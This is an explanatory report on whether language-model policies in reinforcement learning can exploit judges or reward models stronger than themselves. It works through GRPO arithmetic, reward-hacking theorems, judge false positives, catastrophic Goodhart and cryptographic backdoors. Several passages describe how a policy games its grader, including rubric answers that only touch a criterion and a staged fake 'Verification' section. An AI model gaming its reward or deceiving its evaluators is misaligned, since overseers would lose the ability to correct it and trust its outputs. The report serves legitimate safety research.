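# Whether a model in training can exploit a judge much stronger than itself

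## Judges, policies and the question

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. The grader can be a simple program that compares a final number with an answer key, but increasingly it is another language model, which different papers call a reward model, a verifier, a grader or a judge. This report uses "judge" for all of them.

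Judges make mistakes, and the optimiser treats undeserved high scores the same as deserved ones. Some argue that a judge far more capable than the policy would help, because its remaining blind spots would be too obscure for the policy to stumble into. Sceptics reply that the policy doesn't need to be clever, because the training process does the searching. Who is right depends on details of how training works.

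### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, gives the numbers for one such process. The laboratory used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each training step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with some randomness so that the answers differed, and a grader scored all 512.

GRPO compares an answer only with the other answers to the same question. It computes a quantity called the advantage:

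advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The optimiser makes the words of the right answers more probable and the words of the wrong answers less probable. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy, and a penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference copy of itself. Each step covers 32 questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the paper, was trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

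Only differences within a group count, so a judge does no damage by overrating all 16 answers by the same amount, but it does if it overrates one answer relative to the others. The optimiser can reinforce only what the policy has written, so a weakness in the judge has no direct effect until a sampled answer triggers it.

### Kinds of judge

For mathematics and code, DeepSeek-AI checked final answers by rule and ran programs against test cases. It said it avoided learned judges because learned reward models had proved susceptible to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

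Much of what people want from language models has no answer key, though. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples summarising long documents, open-ended research, and questions that depend on subjective trade-offs. DeepSeek-AI itself resorted to learned judges for general requests, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. In the case it documented, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse.

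Laboratories also mix graders in one training process. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an openly released model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, a model that compares each answer with a fixed reference response, and another model that grades research reports against a list of criteria.

The scalar reward model is the oldest of the common designs. It is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. DeepSeek-AI trained its helpfulness judge on 66,000 such pairs and used another of its models to supply the preferences.

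A prompted judge needs no special training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gives an ordinary chat model a problem and a proposed solution and asks whether the final answer is correct, Yes or No. The reward depends on how much more probable "Yes" is than "No". Kenton and colleagues instead ask their judge eight times and use the share of favourable votes.

Rubric graders score an answer against a written list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a rubric has one of each and an answer meets only the essential and optional criteria, it scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked somewhat better than adding up the weights.

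Any of these judges may be given a reference answer. Without one, the judge must either work out whether the policy's answer is right or go by how convincing it looks. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on medical questions with a judge that gave marks from 1 to 10, then tested them on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against physicians' rubrics. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge had no reference answer and 31.7% when it had one. But good reference answers are often missing in the domains where people use judges.

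Most of the relevant experiments use a frozen judge, meaning one whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains against it.

### Measuring whether a judge has been fooled

The training judge's score is the proxy reward. To check whether answers improve as the proxy reward rises, an experimenter needs a second measure to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. A policy is overoptimized when its proxy reward keeps rising after its gold reward has stopped rising.

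Some gold rewards are more trustworthy than others. Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics problems and compared final answers with known ones, which is about as reliable as a gold reward can be. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human opinion and trained other reward models to imitate it. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, distinguish an unattainable "oracle", which is always right, from the "golden" frontier models they used for evaluation. Two human experts checked 50 verdicts from one golden model and found no errors. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the experiment would not reveal errors that the golden model and the training judge both make.

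An exploit is a kind of answer that the judge scores well above its true quality. In an invented example, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the rubric requires the answer to advise against it because of the risk of bleeding. One sampled answer reads, "Ibuprofen and warfarin can interact, and bleeding is an important consideration for anyone on a blood thinner. Take the ibuprofen with food and keep your doctor informed." The judge marks the criterion as met because the answer mentions the interaction, bleeding and the doctor, but a careful reader would notice that it tells the patient to take the drug. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found many real errors of this type, where the judge credits an answer for addressing the criterion's topic even though it never makes the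 required claim.

If the other 15 answers in the group all get the same lower score, GRPO gives the ibuprofen answer an advantage of about 3.9, more than twice what each right answer got in the earlier example. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare exploit the first time it appears.

An exploit can be as simple as an arithmetic error. In one of Wang's runs, the problem was to add the numbers of pictures three children had drawn (5, 8 and 28). The 1.5-billion-parameter policy got every step right except the last, where it gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

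The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It depends on which policy wrote the answers. Before training began, with its threshold set to accept 80% of right answers, Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and 22% of those from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The rate can also change as training changes what the policy writes. A rise in the rate during training is probably the most direct sign that the policy is learning to fool its judge.

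Experimenters also measure how far a policy has moved from where it started, usually with the KL divergence. They sample many answers from the trained policy, compute the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the trained policy than under the starting one, and average the results. The KL divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and zero means the policy hasn't changed.

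Best-of-n sampling puts pressure on a judge without training anything. The policy writes n answers, and the one the judge rates highest is kept. The KL divergence is then exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues went up to the best of 60,000, which is still only about 10 nats. They found that reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence for a comparable effect, so KL divergence is useful for comparing two runs of the same method but of little use for comparing different methods. A small, well-aimed change can also alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

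### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who thinks a strong judge is safe to train against might mean any of these:

- No exploit exists.
- Exploits exist, but this policy will not find them in this run.
- The policy will find exploits, but they will do little harm.

The claim that no exploit exists is very hard to defend for any judge in use. The sum that came to 31 refutes it for one 7-billion-parameter judge, and much larger models also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with a panel of three frontier models, and in about 4% of its verdicts even GPT-5 credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected. Some of those may be the panel's mistakes, but probably not all of them are.

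A judge is "effectively unexploitable" if exploits exist but the policy has no realistic chance of producing them and having them reinforced during the training run. This depends on the judge, the policy and the run together, so the same judge could be effectively unexploitable in a short run but not in a long one. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps with 64 answers per step, or at most 16,000 answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated several hundred times as many. A short run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a long run will avoid it too.

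The claim that exploits do little harm has some support, though less than it first appears. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted the rewards in a coding task. With up to 20% noise, the policy ended within about one percentage point of clean training on average, and with 30%, within about two. But this noise favours no particular kind of answer, so it largely averages out over thousands of samples. The errors of a judge that always ticks the ibuprofen answer don't average out, because they all push the policy in the same direction.

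The study of cheap verifiers comes closer to the question because its errors came from real judges. A policy with 8 billion parameters scored 0.45 on HealthBench after training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as judge, and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. But training with the weakest judge, LFM2 24B, left a policy with 1.7 billion parameters well below its untrained score. Plesner and colleagues did not trace which errors caused which outcomes. Their results show that training with an imprecise judge can often work well, but not what happens once a policy has learned a specific exploit.

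### What "stronger" means

A judge can be stronger than a policy by having more parameters, being better at the task, being better at judging, or having more time to think about each answer. People tend to treat these as interchangeable, but the measurements don't support that.

Size is the easiest measure of a judge's strength, but it is a poor guide to the judge's reliability. In the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more total parameters, agreed on 61.9%. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors favoured the policy. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared judges of different sizes within model families. Bigger judges were more accurate overall and rejected fewer right answers, but their false-positive rates changed erratically with size and often rose.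 Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. This is a problem because a laboratory's most convenient judge is often from the same family as the model it is training.

A model can be good at a task without being good at judging it. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges and found that the better solvers were generally the better judges. But on individual questions, getting the answer right was much less closely linked to correctly judging someone else's answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 25 of 33 measurements of this link fell below 0.3. All eleven judges also tended to call too many answers correct. On one broad test of knowledge, the share of answers that Llama 3.1 405B called correct was 20 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

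Extra effort per answer can improve judging, but it costs more. Lin and colleagues had each judge solve the question first and then use its own solution as the reference. Judging accuracy then tracked solving accuracy much more closely. On the same knowledge test, this improved judging only for models that got more than half of the questions right. In the cheap-verifier study, the golden protocol, which had Claude Opus 4.6 think at length about one criterion at a time, cost $133.20 per 1,000 tasks, against $0.45 for Gemma 4 26B in its quicker training set-up. The researchers kept the golden judges out of training because of the cost.

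Even a direct measure of judging skill can mislead, because experimenters usually measure it on a fixed set of answers. On the harder HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the golden judges about equally well. But training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies in the study, while a copy of Qwen3 8B trained with Qwen3 8B as the judge scored lower than it had before training.

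The capability gap between judge and policy can also close during training, because the policy improves while a frozen judge stays the same. Kenton and colleagues tested their judge on the same mathematics problems as the policy, and it solved about 66% of them. The policy began slightly below that level and passed it soon after training started.

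## Whether fooling inputs exist and whether training can reach them

There is a mathematical reason to expect every learned judge to have exploits. But an exploit does damage only if training reaches it, which depends on what the policy writes during training.

### A theorem about imperfect rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a stand-in for what one really wants. They took a proxy reward, a true reward and a set of policies. The two rewards are "hackable" on that set if it contains policies A and B that they rank in opposite orders:

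J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B), but J_true(A) < J_true(B)

Here J is the total reward a policy earns on average. If no such A and B exist, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the omission is harmless, because the proxy never gives a higher reward to a set of rooms whose true reward is lower. But if the proxy counts only the attic, it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, so the rewards are hackable.

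Even the harmless omission can make the proxy rank a worse policy above a better one once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans only the attic, every day, while policy B cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. The proxy scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, but their true values are 1.0 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a set of policies contains an open set, two rewards can be unhackable on it only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, and the resulting policy is still in the set. The set of all randomised policies qualifies. So does the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best score, so excluding bad policies doesn't avoid the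 problem.

For any finite list of policies and any true reward, by contrast, there is a proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward and still never reverses a ranking. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, to exclude a degenerate case where the policies differ along only one line.) Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on which policies are on the list, which for a judge means the policies that training can produce.

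The open-set case doesn't strictly cover language models, even though they choose words at random with probabilities that training can shift smoothly. A model with 8 billion weights can't set the probability of every continuation of every possible text independently, so the policies it can represent don't contain an open set in the theorem's sense. For infinite sets of that kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example where an interesting unhackable proxy exists and one where it doesn't, but no general rule.

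This gap probably doesn't protect the judge from exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same theorem using gradients, the directions in which each score rises fastest. If some small change to a policy raises one score and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change are an inverted pair. The same step works when the change is to a network's weights. To rule out such changes, the judge's gradient and the true gradient would have to point the same way at every setting of the network's billions of weights that training could reach.

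However, Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The inversion could be tiny, or the judge could be underrating an excellent policy, which is much less worrying. Training may also never reach such a policy. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Training moves roughly in the direction that raises the judge's score, not in whichever direction is worst. For a small enough step, true quality rises too, provided the gradients of score and quality point less than 90 degrees apart.

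*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability standard "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another definition. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. This definition is closer to what someone training a model wants to know.

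A tolerance also makes the standard more useful. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines one for simulated environments by counting an inversion only when the apparent gap and the true gap between two policies both exceed some amount ε. The same idea applies to judges. Suppose the judge's average score is within 0.02 of the true average for every policy training can reach. For the judge to prefer A to B by more than 0.02 while B is really better by more than 0.02, its errors on the two policies would have to total more than 0.04. They can total at most 0.04, so no such inversion is possible.

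A judge that is accurate enough for every policy that training could reach would therefore be safe in a useful sense. This is hard to establish because developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on answers from policies that already exist.

### Turner's objection to robust grading

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against relying on graders in a series of 2022 posts. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Suppose someone wants an AI to make diamonds and builds it to pursue whatever plans a grader rates highly. The AI will then make diamonds only if that is the best way to get high ratings. If a plan without diamonds would rate higher, the AI has an incentive to look for it, and a more intelligent AI will be better at finding it.

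Turner is 95% confident that any such grader can be fooled by inputs unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, the AI searching through them may be superintelligent, and real-world tasks aren't defined precisely enough for a grader to check mechanically. Turner also notes that nobody knows how to write a safe objective even for making diamonds or duplicating a single strawberry, which suggests that the complexity of human values isn't the main obstacle.

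Turner doubts that making the grader smarter as the AI gets smarter would keep the grader ahead. Checking a plan is usually easier than coming up with one, but that may not hold when the plan's author knows how the grader works and has designed the plan to fool it. If that is right, it counts against any scheme for keeping an overseer stronger than the agent, such as Paul Christiano's.

Critics of the posts replied that a grader only has to be good enough that the particular agent it grades can't exploit its remaining errors. They also argued that Turner's preferred alternative, an AI that values diamonds directly, has a similar problem. If training accidentally rewards a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, the AI may come to value the pictures. Another reply was that the objection applies mainly to simple graders that nobody updates, though a frozen judge isn't updated either.

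The reply about "good enough" graders is a short version of the strong-judge position. It is compatible with Turner's 95% figure, which concerns only whether fooling inputs exist.

Turner's argument is also limited to an AI that aims at high grades, and training a network with a grader need not produce one. Turner compares reward to a chisel. Reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded output, but does not necessarily become the network's goal. On this view, a policy that has earned its marks by solving problems does not look for the judge's mistakes and will find them only by accident, which helps the case for a strong judge. But a policy that reasons about how it is graded can write exploits on purpose, including some that would almost never turn up by chance.

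### What a run can sample

The argument for unreachability starts from the fact that training reinforces only what the policy writes. If each answer has probability p of containing a given exploit, the chance that it appears at least once in N answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small.

A one-in-a-million exploit therefore has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million answers, and a one-in-a-billion exploit has a 0.1% chance. The table also covers runs as long as Wang's (16,000 answers) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's (5.3 million).

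| Chance per answer | 16,000 answers | 1 million answers | 5.3 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1.6% | 63% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If a stronger judge's remaining exploits are a thousand times rarer than a weaker judge's, a training run that would almost certainly have found an exploit in the weaker judge probably won't find one in the stronger judge. This is the best argument for a large capability gap between the judge and the model, and it doesn't require the judge to be perfect.

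That arithmetic covers a single exploit, but a judge may have many. A thousand exploits, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, are together as likely to be hit as one with a one-in-a-million chance. The relevant figure is the total probability that the policy writes something the judge overrates. That total can be large: Wang's judge accepted at least 16% of wrong answers before training.

Many of those errors are probably useless to the optimiser. If a judge misses a slip in one sum, the policy gains little by learning to repeat that slip, because it won't fit the next problem. The policy gains far more from a habit that fools the judge on thousands of questions. So a high false-positive rate doesn't prove that a judge has a general exploit that training can reach, though it gives training more errors to build one from.

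### How hard one mistake pushes

A single appearance may not be enough, because the optimiser also has to make the exploit more common. As the ibuprofen example showed, GRPO pushes hard on rare successes. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the size of the push for a judge that gives only 0 or 1. If a share p of the group's answers is accepted, the advantages are

accepted: +√((1 − p)/p)
rejected: −√(p/(1 − p))

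Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers and the judge accepts one of them. Then p is 1/8, the accepted answer gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each rejected answer gets about −0.38. If the judge had accepted half the group, each accepted answer would have an advantage of only 1. A lone accepted answer gets a larger advantage in a larger group, about 7.9 in a group of 64.

If the judge had correctly rejected all eight answers, the policy would have learned nothing from the group. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers contains both accepted and rejected ones as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is now the chance that the judge accepts any one answer. For small p, this is about G times p.

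This makes hard questions especially dangerous. Suppose the policy never answers a set of questions correctly, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of its answers. If the errors are independent, about 8% of groups of eight contain a false positive. At a false-positive rate of 16%, about 75% do. Those groups supply all the training signal from these questions, and all of it reinforces wrong answers. On easier questions, right answers are reinforced too. If the judge accepts four right answers and one wrong one out of eight, each gets an advantage of only about 0.77, and the right answers together get four times as much reinforcement as the wrong one.

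The large advantage on a rare accepted answer also overstates its effect on the group as a whole. Multiplying the advantage of accepted answers by their share p gives √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.33 when the judge accepts one answer in eight and 0.5 when it accepts half. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses the same standardised advantage, and in its analysis this factor determines how strongly a question changes the policy in expectation. Very rare successes still produce a weak signal on average, because most groups contain none.

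*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, over a whole run, GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards raises the probability of success above the reference model's. "Success" means any output the verifier accepts, so if the judge is fallible, false positives count as successes too.

How the gain divides between right answers and exploits depends on their scores. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the starting policy gets a question right 20% of the time and produces an exploit one time in a million, and the judge gives both a score of 1, their probabilities grow by the same factor. The optimal policy then still writes 200,000 right answers for every exploit.

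Now suppose the judge gives right answers 0.8 and the exploit 1.0, and β is 0.01. The exploit gets an extra boost of e^20, or about 485 million, and ends up about 2,400 times as common as right answers. So on questions the policy can solve, a judge that scores bad answers as high as good ones is much safer than one that scores them higher. The calculation assumes that optimisation runs to completion, but a real run can't move towards the exploit until the policy samples it.

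### Stepping stones

The sampling argument is weakest where an exploit can develop gradually. Suppose an exploit has three parts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in an answer. If the parts are independent and the judge gives extra credit only for all three together, the policy needs about a billion answers to find the exploit. If the judge gives some extra credit for each part, training can find the first part after about a thousand answers, make it common, and then find the next, for a total of about 3,000 answers.

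In general, an exploit with k parts, each appearing with probability q, takes about 1/q^k answers to find if only the complete exploit is rewarded, but about k/q if each part is rewarded separately. The figure of 3,000 is optimistic because it assumes that a part becomes routine after one success. If each part had to appear by chance a hundred times first, the total would be about 300,000, which is still more than 3,000 times smaller than a billion.

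Suppose a judge gives an ordinary wrong solution 0.3. It gives 0.4 if the solution ends with a section headed "Verification", 0.6 if that section also states that a second method gave the same result, and 0.9 if it also quotes plausible-looking figures from the second method. The policy can learn the whole deception gradually, because at each step it only has to write a slightly more convincing wrong answer than the others in its group.

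A policy can learn an exploit gradually only if the intermediate steps earn partial credit, which depends on the type of score. A strict pass/fail verdict rewards an incomplete exploit only when it tips a borderline case. A mark from 1 to 10, a weighted rubric or the probability the judge assigns to the word "Yes" can reward each small improvement. Developers like graded scores because they help a policy learn honest skills that it can't acquire all at once, but they can help it learn exploits in the same way.

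Correct rewards can also make a policy more likely to produce an exploit. A policy may learn to write longer solutions because they contain fewer mistakes, and some exploits may work only in long solutions. An exploit that had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at the start of training could have a one-in-a-thousand chance halfway through, even if the judge never wrongly rewarded any part of it. An estimate of p from the starting policy may therefore not hold later in training.

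A strong judge is therefore safe only if its exploits are isolated as well as rare. Greater capability plausibly helps with both, since a judge that detects a finished deception may also detect a half-finished one. But this is an empirical claim about particular judges, and the sampling arithmetic can't establish it.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Developers usually summarise a judge's quality as an average, such as the share of its verdicts that match an expert's. But training selects for high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the judge greatly overrated it. Training against two judges with the same average error can therefore produce very different results.

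Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the judge's error. Their results depend on how quickly the chance of an error above t falls as t grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, it falls at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

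The KL divergence needed to exploit errors depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. If an answer has probability q under the original policy and the new policy gives it a small share α of the time, the KL divergence is about α × log(α/q). Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. Errors above 1,000 then have a one-in-a-billion chance. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.16 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gets a similar gain with 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e^(−t), either policy has a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

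Kwa and colleagues prove that when a proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no more useful than it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A KL penalty can't rule out these policies because they hardly differ from the starting policy. But the theorem shows only that they exist. To reach one, a training run would still have to sample the one-in-a-billion answer that the proxy greatly overrates.

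The result also doesn't apply to judges with bounded scores, which include most prompted and rubric-based judges. The concern is mainly with unbounded scalar reward models. Even with these, GRPO limits the damage from any one extreme score, because dividing by the group's standard deviation caps the advantage. In a group of 16, an answer that scores a million gets no larger an advantage than the ibuprofen answer did. But the extreme score flattens the differences between the other 15 answers, so the policy learns little else from the group.

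Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and also independent of true value, true value can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They doubt that independence holds in practice and give an example of what can go wrong without it. In the example, true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores unusually good and unusually bad answers exactly right, but its errors on answers between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2. Those errors average zero, so the judge is unbiased at every level of quality.

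Suppose training keeps only answers that the judge scores above 5. About one answer in 3.5 million deserves such a score, while about one in 190 is a mediocre answer that gets one through a chance error by the judge. Nearly every answer kept is therefore mediocre, and raising the threshold makes the imbalance worse. A test of the judge's average accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, which comes from where the judge's errors fall.

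Kwa and colleagues also examined two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and had Starling score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. This is indirect evidence about the models' errors, because they measured total reward and had no true value to subtract from it.

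They then used an optimisation method to search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama chat model was about −1,340, or roughly one chance in 10^582, so no training run would sample it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the starting policy and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

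This is a clear example of a high-scoring input that exists but is out of reach. It doesn't show that Starling was safe to train against, because the search could assemble any string of tokens, including ones no language model would write. A model in training might have been far more likely to write fluent exploits. Gao and colleagues had already found overoptimisation with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because the reward model's errors and an answer's true value are dependent, so pursuing high-error answers also favours features that make answers worse.

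### Exploits that are hard to compute

An exploit could also exist but take too much computation to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that a classifier can be protected in this way.

One construction starts with a classifier that small changes to its input can fool, and adds a digital signature to every genuine input. A signature is a short code that is easy to check but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, infeasible to forge without a secret key. The new classifier checks the signature first and refuses any input whose signature doesn't match, so an attacker who alters the input needs a new signature. Fooling inputs still exist, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every signature until one worked, but an attacker with realistic computing power can't find them. In the full construction,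 each input carries its own checking key, encoded so that small changes can't replace it.

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, that wherever realistic attackers do much worse than unlimited ones, some problem must be hard to solve even in typical cases. They left open whether practical tasks such as image recognition can offer this protection.

A policy in training has limited computing power, as the theory assumes, but the theory's use of signatures doesn't fit training. In the construction, whoever generates the genuine inputs signs them, whereas a policy writes its answers from scratch. To protect a judge this way, somebody would have to sign only the good answers, and anyone who could do that reliably would already have a perfect judge. An ordinary judge has no cryptographic protection for its blind spots, and people who search for weaknesses in trained networks often find them.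 For example, weak adversaries learned to beat superhuman Go programs.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, shows that a malicious trainer can use digital signatures to give any model a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its output on inputs carrying a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who can only query the model can detect the backdoor. For one family of learning methods, the trainer can tamper with the random numbers used in training to hide a backdoor even from someone who inspects all the weights and training data.

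Whoever held the key could exploit a judge with this kind of backdoor, but a policy without the key would have essentially no chance of triggering it. So a learned judge can have exploits that are computationally out of reach. But an adversary designed these exploits to be hard to find, whereas no one designed the errors that judges pick up from imperfect data.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) addresses rules that enter a model through its training labels, which is much closer to how a judge acquires a bias from the people or models that labelled its data. If training on labelled examples can install a hidden rule, that training procedure is also a way to learn the rule, so anyone with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can rerun it and recover the rule. A rule too hard to learn from examples can't get into the model this way. The argument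 extends to reward models trained on poisoned preference pairs.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using hidden rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a secret position in the input, the attacker's success at installing the rule rose together with the defender's success at recovering it. When the key made recovery a hard cryptographic problem, both success rates stayed at chance.

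By this reasoning, a bias that a judge learned from its labels can't be cryptographically hidden from a policy that sees enough scored examples. But the theorem assumes that those examples include the trigger, and Kaneko points out that examples containing a sparse trigger can be hard to obtain. A policy gets its examples only by writing them, so a judge is protected from this kind of exploit by how rarely the policy writes one, and training can make the policy write them more often.

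## Scaling experiments on reward-model size

Researchers can test whether larger judges are harder to exploit by building judges of several sizes, optimising against each and tracking the gold reward. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this kind in 2022, and later studies still use their design.

### A reward model in place of people

The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They left out two smaller judges because these did little better than guess. The policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained to imitate answers written by people.

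The researchers then froze each judge and optimised against it, using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning method that GRPO modifies. Most runs had no KL penalty, so only PPO's limit on the size of each update constrained the policy.

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a judge with 12 million parameters chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Results for single questions fluctuate like this, but the averages over many questions follow smooth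 curves.

### Two formulas with a peak

Gao and colleagues described those curves with two formulas. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and wrote R for the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The judge affects both the coefficient α, which describes how much gold reward the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and β, which describes how strongly overoptimization reduces that gain.

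To find the peak, set the slope of each curve to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is therefore at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

Because β is in an exponent, a modest improvement in it can move the reinforcement-learning peak very far. The table illustrates this with made-up coefficients, keeping α = 1 throughout.

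| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n peak | d ≈ 1.7 (best of about 43) | d = 2.5 (best of about 1,400) |
| Reinforcement-learning peak | d ≈ 10.3 | d ≈ 54.6 |
| Gold reward at that peak | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| Distance at which reinforcement learning has lost all its gains | d ≈ 28 | d ≈ 148 |

The gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, so a gain of 10.9 isn't realistic. But the formula does imply that cutting β by a third lets the policy move about five times as far from its starting point before its answers start getting worse. The gold score still peaks at some distance for any positive β. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started.

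The researchers found both formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to the best of 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to the best of 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

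### What a larger judge changed

With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every judge, while β fell smoothly as judges got larger. The fall was roughly logarithmic, which means that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered β by about the same amount. (With best-of-n, β also fell, but α changed too.)

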